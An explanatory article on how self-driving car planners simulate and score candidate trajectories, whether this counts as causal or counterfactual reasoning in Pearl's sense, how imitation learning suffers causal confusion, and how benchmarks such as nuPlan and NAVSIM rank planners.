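# Planning in self-driving cars as simulation of alternative futures, and whether it amounts to counterfactual reasoning

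## What a driving planner does, and what the charge of lacking counterfactual reasoning means

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides how the car should move over the next few seconds. Many planners do this by simulation. They generate several candidate trajectories (sequences of positions and speeds over time), predict what would follow if the car drove each one, and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. Engineers call the car that the planner controls the ego car, to distinguish it from everyone else on the road.

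Machine learning supplies more and more of the software in self-driving cars. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a well-known critic of the field, argues that learning systems pick up correlations from data and cannot work out what would happen if someone acted differently, or what would have happened if they had. A planner that simulates alternative futures looks like an obvious exception, but whether it is one depends on what it computes and on what exactly Pearl denies.

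### A left turn, from sensors to steering

Suppose an ego car has stopped at a junction in a country that drives on the right, and has to turn left across the oncoming lane. The light is green in both directions. One car is approaching from 75 metres away at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). These numbers are invented but ordinary.

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) splits the driving task into perception, situation interpretation (which many engineers call "prediction"), planning and control. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of things, such as an oncoming car 75 metres ahead, a pedestrian on the far kerb, two lanes and a green light. Prediction estimates what each road user could do next. If the oncoming car holds its speed, it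 reaches the junction in five seconds, but the driver could also brake, speed up or turn off.

The planner must then choose between going and waiting. If the ego car has to travel 16 metres to get its rear bumper out of the oncoming lane, and it accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared, it covers that distance in four seconds (½ × 2 × 4² = 16), one second before the other car arrives. Whether one second is enough depends on the planner's scoring rule, which trades off factors such as collision risk, progress and comfort. The control system converts the winning trajectory into steering angles, throttle and brake pressure.

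A planner's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks, normally a few seconds. *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plans four seconds ahead, as eight positions half a second apart. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model whose trajectories last 6.4 seconds. The difference matters for the left turn because a four-second plan ends just as the ego car clears the lane, with the other car still 15 metres away, so it leaves out the moment when that car drives through the junction.

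Such short plans work because the planner replaces them, typically several times a second. The car drives the first fraction of a plan, and then the planner makes a new one from fresh sensor data. A wrong guess about the oncoming driver's speed three seconds from now does little harm if the next plan corrects it. But once the front of the ego car is in the oncoming lane, the car can no longer wait at the line. Large models can also be slow to replan. In the experiments of Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 took 2.30 seconds, and the oncoming car would cover about 35 metres in that time.

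In a modular stack, perception, prediction, planning and control are separate programs. Each passes a readable result to the next, so an engineer investigating a bad turn can check whether perception missed a car or the planner misjudged the gap. The drawbacks, according to Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, are that developers tune each part for its own target (the detector for detection accuracy, the planner for safe driving) and that errors can accumulate along the chain. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists first among the limits of such stacks that hand-written planning rules cannot cover every situation on the road, because the range of situations is effectively unbounded.

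An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network that takes in sensor data and produces a trajectory. Developers train the whole network on the quality of the driving. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small network that in 1988 produced steering commands from camera and laser range finder data. Many end-to-end networks still produce intermediate outputs such as detected cars, so the border with modular stacks is blurry. End-to-end systems also differ in whether they compare alternatives. CausalDrive, the system of Wei and colleagues, generates a set of candidate trajectories and uses a trained ranker to choose among them, while other end-to-end networks produce only one trajectory.

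### World models

To predict what follows from a candidate trajectory, a planner needs a model that maps the present scene and an action to a later scene, usually called a world model. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) calls this one of the most overloaded terms in AI. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, and sorts today's versions by output: renderers produce pixels, simulators produce the state of a scene (positions, speeds, shapes), and planners produce actions.

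For driving, the useful sense of "world model" is any model, hand-written or learned, that predicts how the scene evolves given what the ego car does. The arithmetic above used a crude world model of the oncoming car: "position equals starting position plus speed times time." A far more complex example is a video generator that takes recent camera frames and a steering command and produces the frames the cameras would record next. Some learned models instead predict a latent, a compressed internal representation of the scene. Mixtures are common. Chen and colleagues describe a system that pairs a traffic model that ignores the ego car with a "kinematic bicycle" equation, which treats the ego car as having one front and one rear wheel and computes its next position from speed and steering angle.

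The relevant difference between these models is the source of their knowledge about consequences. An engineer derived the bicycle equation from mechanics. Any such knowledge in a video generator comes from recorded driving, which shows only what happened after the actions people chose.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, wrote that current machine learning works almost entirely in a statistical mode, and that such systems "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection". The argument rests on a ranking of questions into three levels, which Pearl and Mackenzie call the ladder of causation in *The Book of Why*. Here is a question about the left turn for each rung.

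1. Association, written P(y | x): the probability of y, given that we see x. In recorded drives where a car turned left into a five-second gap, how often did the oncoming driver brake hard?
2. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)): the probability of y if someone sets x from outside, whatever normally determines it. If the ego car turns now, will the oncoming driver brake hard?
3. Counterfactual, written P(y_x | x′, y′): the probability that y would have followed x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened. The ego car turned and the oncoming driver braked hard. Would that driver have braked if the ego car had waited?

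In the left turn, association and intervention can have different answers because human drivers choose when to turn. Some turned because the oncoming driver flashed the headlights to let them through, and in those drives nobody braked hard. The recordings therefore contain many smooth turns into short gaps, but an ego car that turns into the same gap without the flash may have a less smooth turn. The flash is a confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome. Pearl holds that passive observation alone cannot show what an intervention would do, however large the dataset. That takes an experiment, or assumptions about what causes what.

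Questions on the counterfactual rung require still more. A trial in which a coin toss decided whether to go or wait at thousands of left turns would give the rate of hard braking under each choice. It wouldn't tell us whether one particular driver who braked hard would have done so under the other choice, since that driver may have braked for a dog. Similarly, in Pearl's medical example, we cannot rerun a drug trial on the patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. To answer such questions, we need a model of the mechanisms at work, which we can then fit to the particular episode.

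The word "counterfactual" causes some confusion here because driving researchers often use it for questions on the intervention rung of Pearl's ladder. Wei and colleagues, for example, build "counterfactual trajectories", which approximate how the ego car would proceed if every other road user disappeared. They write this as the trajectory under do(A = ∅), where A stands for the surrounding traffic. The expression describes an intervention because it includes no actual outcome.

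The charge is partly a report on the state of the art in 2018, when Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not met before. Newer systems could make that part out of date, but not the formal part, because it concerns kinds of information. Optimising a function of observed data yields answers only about association, however good the objective or big the network. Pearl and Mackenzie mention self-driving cars among the advances that might make readers doubt this, but they still place learning machines on the bottom rung, next to an owl that anticipates where a rat will run. Their verdict is limited to systems that use only observational data and have no causal model.

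### Copying the driver

The charge applies most strongly to imitation learning, a common way of building a driving system in which developers train a network to reproduce recorded human or expert driving. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the network receives what the driver could see and learns to output what the driver did. The training does not distinguish the reasons for an action from things that merely accompany it.

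de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the danger with two imagined networks. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the network with more information drives badly, because the dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. In the recordings that rule works almost perfectly. On the road the light never comes on, since nobody has braked yet.

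De Haan and colleagues take their driving evidence from an earlier experiment by another group, who trained two networks of the same design in the video game GTA V and gave only one of them the ego car's past positions. The network with the history predicted held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it went little more than half as far, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The spread in the collision counts is nearly as large as the averages, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the network with the history did worse on all three driving measures. De Haan and colleagues got a similar result in the Atari game Pong. When they printed the player's previous action on the screen, error on held-out recordings fell, but so did scores in play.

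They also put the diagnosis in Pearl's terms. The previous state and action influence both what the driver sees and what the driver does next, which creates correlations that hold only while the expert is driving. To work when it replaces the expert, a policy has to model p(A | do(X)), the probability of the expert's action A if someone set the observation X by hand. Switching the brake light on by hand doesn't change the expert's driving, so the light isn't a cause of the expert's actions.

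This do() applies to the observation, whereas the one in the left-turn example applies to the ego car's action. An imitator has to model what causes the expert to act, while a planner that compares candidates has to predict what its own action will cause. A system can fail at one task but not the other. Causal confusion, as de Haan and colleagues use the idea, is a failure to model what causes the expert to act.

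Suppose a car waits ten seconds to turn left, and the recording has ten frames a second. In about 99 of the 100 frames, the right action is to stay stopped, as in the frame before. A network that learns "if stopped, stay stopped" scores about 99% but misses the frame in which the gap opens. Chen and colleagues give the same example with a red light, where the correlation between zero speed and braking breaks only when the light changes. Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem, and *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as different groups' names for the same problem. Hiding the past actions from the network doesn't solve it, because the network commonly learns to recover them from the sequence of images. The usual check for overfitting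 doesn't catch it either. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that the error is low on both the training data and the held-out data.

The repairs tend to have drawbacks or to work only in particular cases. Developers can give the network a single frame without the history, but then it can hardly tell how fast the oncoming car is moving, which it needs to know for the left turn. They can hide the ego car's past motion in half of the training examples, or give extra weight to the frames in which the driver changed course. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews such remedies and finds that each instance of the problem has needed either its own fix or an expert to supply the right action during training, which is expensive. It also finds that no fix has been shown to carry over to other instances.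 Some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and attribute the same symptoms to covariate shift, meaning that the network's own driving takes it into situations that the recordings lack.

A recording can also leave the driver's reasons ambiguous, and cleaning the inputs won't resolve this. Wei and colleagues point out that, over a short horizon, a driver who intends to turn left may make the same lane change as one who intends to drive straight on aggressively. A network that copies the lane change doesn't learn which intention produced it.

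### Where end-to-end systems stood in 2026

By 2026 some driving models, including Alpamayo-1.5, wrote out their reasoning before they produced a trajectory. Cercola and colleagues tested whether Alpamayo-1.5's plans respond to an obstacle in its lane. In the driving simulator CARLA, they built pairs of scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in one of them. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the sampled trajectories entered the space it occupied.

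The network had encoded the obstacle, since a simple linear readout of its internal visual representation separated the blocked scenes from the clear ones almost perfectly. But the planned speed mostly followed the ego car's recent speed. On recorded drives, deleting the speed history shifted the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the written reasoning shifted it least.

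That might not matter if the model could correct itself while approaching the obstacle, so Cercola and colleagues also let it drive and replan in reconstructions of real scenes, where they made the car in front stop. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its normal run and hit the stopped car in 13. When they used the obstacle's exact position to push the same network's trajectories towards a stop, the collisions fell to zero, so the network could produce the necessary braking. All the hazards were simulated, because recorded driving contains almost no cases of a moving car that still has to brake for a stationary obstacle in its path. The study doesn't trace the habit back to training, so calling it the copycat problem is an inference, though the symptom fits.

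Other evidence from the same year is more favourable. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) erased the road users detected by SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, one at a time and measured how far its plan moved. Road users that could physically affect the ego car, according to a hand-written geometric rule, had on average 9.5 times the influence of the rest. In single frames, however, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan as much as a genuine hazard did. The sample was small, at 81 frames. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers altered three networks' internal predictions of where other cars would go, and the networks' internal plans for the ego car changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases. So these networks use what they represent about other cars in about six cases out of ten.

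Open-loop tests can miss a planner's failures because they compare the planned trajectory with a recording, so the plan never changes what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in simulation and its choices affect what it faces next. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) reports both kinds of test on a model with up to 90% of its visual information removed. The model's average open-loop error stayed between 0.311 and 0.329 metres, but its closed-loop safety score fell by as much as 31.5%.

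### The reply

An imitator estimates what the expert would do here, while a planner that compares candidates simulates what would follow from each one. For the left turn, it takes the scene as given, sets the ego car's action to "turn now," and runs a rollout, a step-by-step simulation of what follows. Then it does the same for "wait." The trajectory it simulates doesn't depend on how often, or why, human drivers turned into such a gap. In the causal diagrams that de Haan and colleagues use, intervening on a variable deletes every arrow that leads into it, and imposing a trajectory in a simulator does the same for the ego car's action. On this view, "what if I do this?" is a routine calculation, because the planner computes P(outcome | do(turn now)) every time it replans.

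Pearl's own writing supports the reply to a surprising degree. He wrote in 2018 that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by exercising the actions available to them. Pearl and Mackenzie place early tool users on the intervention rung if they plan rather than merely imitate. Their example of planning is a band of mammoth hunters who change one entry in a mental model, from eight hunters to nine, and estimate the odds again. The description also fits a trajectory planner well, with the moment of turning in place of the number of hunters. Pearl and Mackenzie also read the laws of physics as statements about what would happen under changed conditions. The bicycle equation is such a statement, and no one had to extract it from driving logs. A planner that uses it has a causal model of at least the ego car, and the charge was aimed at systems that have no causal model.

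Someone who sides with Pearl can accept all of this and still object. Exercising an action means trying it in the world, but a rollout tries it in a model, so the result holds on the road only as far as the model gets the consequences right. The ego car's own motion is easy to predict, but equations of motion can't predict whether the oncoming driver will brake. The planner's designers have to assume an answer or learn one from recordings, and those recordings include the drivers who flashed their headlights.

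The counterfactual rung also requires an actual outcome to reason back from, which a planner lacks because it chooses before the outcome occurs. It can compare a thousand futures for the left turn without computing whether a driver who braked would still have done so if the ego car had waited. Engineers could use the same simulator to address that question after the drive, but they would first have to make it reproduce what happened, including whatever that driver was reacting to.

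## How a planner simulates and scores candidate trajectories

A planner that compares futures often replans ten times a second. Each time, it generates candidate trajectories, works out how the car would move along each one, predicts where other road users will be, scores the results and selects the trajectory with the best score.

PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model) is a good example of the loop because it has no trained parts and its designers published each step. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues built it for nuPlan, a planning benchmark that uses recorded driving, and described it in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023).

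### Generating candidates

A car can drive the next four seconds in infinitely many ways, and the planner has time to check only a few. Lanes help narrow them down. *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling, Kammel and colleagues, 2010) uses coordinates that bend with the road, measuring distance along the lane and distance to the side. These make it easy to describe keeping a speed, merging, following and stopping. For example, stopping behind a van becomes reaching a point 25 metres along the lane, at zero sideways distance and zero speed. A planner that samples along the lane lays out a grid of such end points and joins the car's current position to each with a smooth curve. Five sideways positions, four final speeds and three durations give 60 candidates.

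PDM-Closed makes do with 15. It searches the map for a chain of lanes that leads to the destination and takes the line down their middle. Then it uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old, to decide how fast to drive along that line:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s₀/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, a the acceleration limit, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s₀ the safety margin and δ an exponent. Engineers set a, v₀, s₀ and δ by hand. With a = 1 metre per second squared, δ = 4 and a car at two thirds of its target speed, the formula gives an acceleration of about 0.8 metres per second squared on an empty road. When the gap equals the safety margin, the car brakes gently, at 0.2, and at half that gap it brakes at 3.2.

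Dauner and colleagues could not find one target speed that worked everywhere, since some made the car aggressive and others left it making too little progress. So PDM-Closed runs the formula with five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit) along each of three lines (the middle of the lane and one metre to either side). None of the 15 candidates changes lane, so the planner can't find a lane change even when that is the best move.

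The main alternative to sampling is to optimise a single trajectory. The planner starts from a rough guess and repeatedly adjusts it to improve its score, while respecting limits on steering, acceleration and distance to obstacles. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses this approach with a ranked set of driving rules. An optimiser can find trajectories that no sampling grid contains, but it tends to stay close to its starting guess. If the guess passes a van on the left, the optimiser will probably never find the gap on the right. Some planners therefore use a search to choose the rough path first.

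*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) gives some evidence that this pairing works. It compares 16 textbook planners with the learned planner of UniAD, an end-to-end network, in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM. The textbook planners also received their picture of the scene from UniAD. Nine of them scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The two best both optimised a path that a search had found, and the top one scored 41.8 against UniAD's 32.1. All 16 collided less often per step driven. The two best also completed more of the route, while the others drove more slowly and got less far.

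### Rolling the candidates forward

A candidate is a line with speeds attached, and a real car won't follow it exactly, so PDM-Closed also simulates the car's control system. At each tenth of a second, a standard control algorithm (a linear quadratic regulator) calculates the steering and acceleration that would keep the car near the line, and the kinematic bicycle model computes how the car moves in response. Each four-second simulation takes 40 steps, so 15 candidates take 600. The planner then scores the path the simulated car drove, including any drift from the line.

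PDM-Closed treats other road users much more simply. It assumes that each vehicle and pedestrian will keep its present speed and heading for eight seconds, the same crude model as in the left-turn example. A driver who has just started to brake therefore gets the same forecast as one who hasn't.

PDM-Closed uses this one forecast for all 15 candidates, so at every moment the oncoming car is in the same place whether the ego car goes or waits. In Pearl's notation, the planner computes an outcome under do(turn now), assuming that nobody reacts to the turn. Frequent replanning reduces the resulting errors, and a full pass through the loop takes PDM-Closed only 91 milliseconds. The assumption is least realistic at merges and in dense traffic, where drivers make room for one another. Some planners use forecasts that change with the candidate.

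### Scoring and selecting

The planner now needs one number for each simulated drive. PDM-Closed's scoring function has become a benchmark metric in its own right, the PDM score (PDMS). *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of the same name, defines it for a single scene as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
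- DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a safe reference drive covers.
- TTC, time to collision, is 0 if at any moment the car would hit another road user within a set time by carrying on straight at its current speed.
- C, comfort, depends on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

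Suppose a delivery van has stopped 30 metres ahead, partly in the ego car's lane. The subscores in this table are invented.

| Candidate | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane, keep speed | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Slow down, pass one metre to the left | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The first candidate hits the van. Its weighted average is 7/12 because it makes full progress and drives smoothly, but the collision sets NC to 0, and multiplying by NC makes its final score 0. Stopping scores (1.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 8.5/12 and passing scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 11/12, so the planner passes the van.

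If a cyclist is coming the other way and the forecast brings the cyclist close enough to set the passing candidate's TTC term to 0, that candidate's score falls to (4 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.50, and stopping wins with 0.71. The choice can therefore depend entirely on a guess about where the cyclist will be in three seconds. It can also depend on the weights, which people chose. With the weights above, one near miss lowers the score as much as making no progress at all. The weights may matter less than expected, at least for ranking systems, since the top three entries in NAVSIM's 2024 competition kept their places when the organisers gave the three weighted terms equal weight.

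PDM-Closed selects the candidate with the highest score and extends it from four seconds to eight. Because all 15 candidates may be bad, the planner replaces the selected trajectory with an emergency brake if following it would lead to a collision within two seconds.

### PDM-Closed against learned planners

nuPlan contains 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It sets up a scene from a recording and lets the planner drive for 15 seconds. The planner receives the true positions of all road users and a detailed map, so perception errors play no part. In the non-reactive mode, the other road users replay the recording. In the reactive mode, the other vehicles follow IDM. The closed-loop score resembles the PDM score, with some extra terms such as keeping to the speed limit, and runs from 0 to 100. A separate open-loop score measures how close the planned trajectory comes to the one that the human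 driver took.

Dauner and colleagues ran these planners on 1,118 scenes:

| Planner | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM (formula alone) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Recorded human drive | 80 | 94 | 100 |

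In closed loop, every learned planner scored below plain IDM, which compares no candidates. PDM-Closed uses the same formula as IDM but also generates, simulates and scores candidate trajectories, which raised the score by 15 points in reactive traffic and 17 in replayed traffic. This is good evidence that these steps help, but PDM-Closed's scoring function closely follows nuPlan's metric, so the planner chose trajectories by nearly the same criteria the benchmark used to grade it. *MDG* (2025), which presents a learned planner, marks PDM-Closed with an asterisk in its results for this reason.

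The open-loop scores rank the planners in nearly the reverse order. PDM-Open, a small network that receives the centreline and the ego car's recent motion, has the best open-loop score. It receives no information about other road users, so it can't avoid them, yet it predicts the human driver's path better than networks that receive the whole scene. When Dauner and colleagues lowered IDM's acceleration limit from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its reactive closed-loop score dropped from 77 to 54.

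The disagreement has two causes. The open-loop score penalises a trajectory for differing from the human's, even if the difference is harmless, such as choosing the other of two suitable lanes. It also doesn't capture errors that build up. When PDM-Open drives, a small mistake in one step becomes part of its input in the next, and in one published example it starts extrapolating its own errors after half a second and eventually leaves the road.

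The 2023 nuPlan competition required both open-loop and closed-loop scores, and Dauner and colleagues won it with a hybrid that keeps PDM-Closed's trajectory for the first two seconds and uses a network to adjust the positions after that. The benchmark's control algorithm uses only the first two seconds when it drives the car, so the adjustments change the open-loop score without changing the driving. In the version Dauner and colleagues recommend, the open-loop score rose from 42 to 84 and both closed-loop scores did not change.

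### What later tests did to the ranking

*CaRL* (2025) has since reported the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed on the same 1,118 scenes in both traffic modes, with scores of 93.1 in reactive traffic and 93.9 in replayed traffic. Its margin was only about a point, and scores in the nineties leave little room to tell planners apart, so tests that changed the scenes or the traffic were more informative.

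Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first looked for difficult scenes among the existing ones and found 51 where PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of these the simulation itself had failed, for example by starting the ego car off the road, and in eight more the IDM cars did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. So they built their own benchmark, interPlan, by adding construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes to nuPlan scenes.

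PDM-Closed scored 42 on the 80 interPlan scenes, down from 92. It never reached the goal lane when the route required a lane change, because none of its 15 candidates changes lanes. In the jaywalker scenes it scored 48, against 66 for plain IDM, which Hallgarten and colleagues attribute partly to how short a future it considers when it compares speeds. It still beat all the other existing planners overall, and the best learned ones scored 25. When a language model picked the manoeuvre (follow the lane, merge, overtake, wait) and PDM-Closed worked out the trajectory, the score rose to 53, though a larger version of the language model did worse.

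*RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that a rule-based planner that can change lanes nearly doubled the previous best rule-based score on interPlan, and that combining it with a learned planner reached 74. PDM-Closed therefore failed there because of its particular candidates and rules. Simulating and scoring hand-made candidates can work in rare scenes too.

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out that an IDM car follows the vehicle ahead and can't react to one in the next lane, so IDM traffic is a poor test of merging. They replaced IDM with SMART, a network that learned from human driving to predict how all the cars in a scene will move, half a second at a time. The planners they tested generally scored lower with SMART, some by more than others, and their ranking changed.

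*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of change with a different learned traffic model. On randomly selected scenes, PDM-Closed stayed first among the planners, though its score fell from 91.6 with IDM traffic to 90.6. On a harder selection, it fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, rose from 68.8 to 75.7 and overtook it. The recorded human drives also rose there, from 68.8 to 85.9, which suggests that the new traffic is closer than IDM traffic to what the human drivers met.

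The reversal may exaggerate how well learned planners drive, because in nuPlan-R only the road users that interact most with the ego car respond to it. The rest replay the recording, which favors a planner that drives like the recorded human. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* adds that planners that don't imitate are at a disadvantage even in IDM traffic, because some terms of the nuPlan score reward agreement with the human's drive.

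A closed-loop score depends on the simulated traffic as well as on the planner. In one test in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a planner built on SMART scored 36.8 among cars that SMART also controlled, 23.7 among aggressive simulated drivers and 10.0 among cautious ones.

### NAVSIM and replayed traffic

nuPlan gives planners a list of objects, so it can't test an end-to-end system that needs camera images. A closed-loop test of such a system has to produce new images whenever the car leaves the recorded path, which is hard to do realistically. NAVSIM avoids the problem by asking for only one decision. The system receives real sensor data from the start of a scene and returns a four-second trajectory. The benchmark drives a simulated car along it with the same kind of controller and bicycle equation that PDM-Closed uses, replays everyone else from the recording, and computes the PDM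 score.

This score improves on measuring the distance to the human's path because a safe alternative can get full marks. *NAVSIM* checked the score on 151 planners, and within each of five types of planner it tracked the nuPlan closed-loop score better than the distance-based score did. The benchmark also leaves out scenes that are too easy. This filtering lowered the score of a car that held its speed and heading from 79 to 22, and raised the human drivers' score from 91 to 95.

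NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, so it can't test how other drivers would respond to the planner's choices. Suppose that in the left-turn recording the human waited while the oncoming car drove through at a steady speed. If the system under test chooses to turn, the oncoming car still drives through at that speed, though a real driver might have braked or honked. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this kind of test to stepping into a video replay and calls it insufficient.

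The system plans only once in NAVSIM, so the test also doesn't show whether its errors would build up over a longer drive. *BLUE* (2026) and *S2Planner* (2026) both mention this limitation when they report their NAVSIM results. The score doesn't account for traffic lights or stop signs, and it doesn't penalize the ego car when another vehicle hits it from behind.

*S2Planner* warns that the formula should be applied to each scene, never to a system's average subscores. In NAVSIM's own figures, TransFuser, a well-known end-to-end system, averaged 97.7 for collisions, 92.8 for staying on the road, 92.8 for time to collision, 79.2 for progress and 100 for comfort. Putting those averages into the formula gives about 80, but its actual score was 84.0. The actual score is higher because failures tend to fall in the same scenes, and a scene that already scores 0 can't lose any more.

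Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM competition, uses a modified form of the simulate-and-score loop in an end-to-end system. Its network predicts the subscores that the simulator would give each of many sampled trajectories. It combines these with a measure of how humanlike each trajectory looks and picks the best one. The simulation happens during training, and on the road the network only estimates its result. Hydra-MDP scored 91.3, compared with 84 or less for systems that output a single trajectory.

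By January 2026, learned systems had almost reached the human PDM score of 94.8. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.0 to 94.6 for DrivoR, which uses only cameras, and 89.1 for PDM-Closed. But in the closed-loop HUGSIM tests, DrivoR scored 35.3, below the best textbook planner's 41.8. Another learned system, WA-JEPA, came first with 44.9. The two scales differ, so the drop from 94 to 35 means little by itself, but the change in ranking is the reason to read a near-human PDM score as a result about single four-second decisions.

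### What companies have disclosed

Some companies have described planners that generate candidate trajectories and choose among them, though in much less detail than the academic work. Tesla described one at its 2022 AI Day. According to notes on the talk by chshih2 (2023), in *Tesla autopilot planning*, the planner took its goals from the lane network or from paths learned from human driving, and used optimisation or a neural network to produce a rough trajectory for each goal. It then simulated each trajectory until the car would interact with someone or reach an intermediate goal. The score covered collisions, comfort and the likelihood of an intervention, which here means the human driver taking over, not an intervention in Pearl's sense. Posts reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Similarities Between Tesla FSD And Cruise, Argo AI, & Waymo* say that the software had to choose a trajectory every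 50 milliseconds. An earlier account of Tesla's planner, 42HOW's *Algorithm expert Andrej explains* (2022), reports 2,500 searches in 1.5 milliseconds for one lane change.

That description may be out of date. Elon Musk has since said that version 12.5.5 of Tesla's driving software uses "end-to-end neural nets" to turn camera images into driving decisions (TechYes, 2024). An end-to-end network can still compare candidate trajectories internally, as Hydra-MDP does, but it is not publicly known whether Tesla's current network does.

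Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, uses what Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, calls a proposer-ranker architecture. The proposer offers only trajectories that a truck can physically drive. The ranker scores them, the truck starts on the best one, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Aurora's engineers write some rules into the system, such as not leaving the roadway and not avoiding one collision by causing another. The rest of the ranking comes mostly from expert driving, through a reward function that Aurora trains to make the experts' choices the most probable. The score therefore depends partly on what a good driver would choose, as in imitation learning, and not only on predicted consequences. Bagnell doesn't publish the number of proposals or the learned function. Motional, a robotaxi developer, has described a similar arrangement with a network that encodes the scene,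 a generator and a ranker.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, December 2025) describes one large model that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate onboard layer that verifies those trajectories. In August 2026 Waymo added that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if one risks a collision. A system could check trajectories for violations without ranking them by their outcomes, or the reverse. Waymo's posts don't specify how many trajectories the model proposes, how the system chooses among them, or what the car does when the layer rejects one.

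## How planners model other drivers' reactions

PDM-Closed forecasts traffic as if no other driver reacts to the ego car. This does little harm on an open road, but in a dense merge it can bring the car to a halt.

Suppose the ego car's lane is ending and it has to join a slow line of traffic. All the cars are 4.8 metres long, and the gaps in the line are 2.4 metres. No gap in the forecast is long enough, so every candidate that enters the line ends in a predicted collision and scores 0. The planner picks a candidate that waits, and a tenth of a second later it repeats the calculation with the same result. A human driver gets in by edging across until somebody makes room, but the planner's forecast never includes another driver making room.

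### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Trautman and Krause (2010) described it in *Unfreezing the Robot* for robots moving through pedestrian crowds. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

The further ahead a planner forecasts a pedestrian's position, the larger the area where that pedestrian could be. In a crowd, these areas soon cover the floor and seem to leave the robot no safe path. Several research groups therefore worked on sharper forecasts of individual people, which help in a sparse crowd. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a planner can freeze even with an exact forecast of each person's path, taken individually. People who walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder leave no opening in such a forecast, even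 if they would step apart to let it through.

Trautman's planner instead forecasts everyone's path together, including the robot's, and gives more probability to combinations in which people make room for one another. The thesis reports 488 test runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At nearly one person per square metre, the best version of this planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. Ignoring people's reactions can make a robot dangerous as well as slow. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's, and in one case a robot that didn't expect people to make way hit a wall while trying to avoid them.

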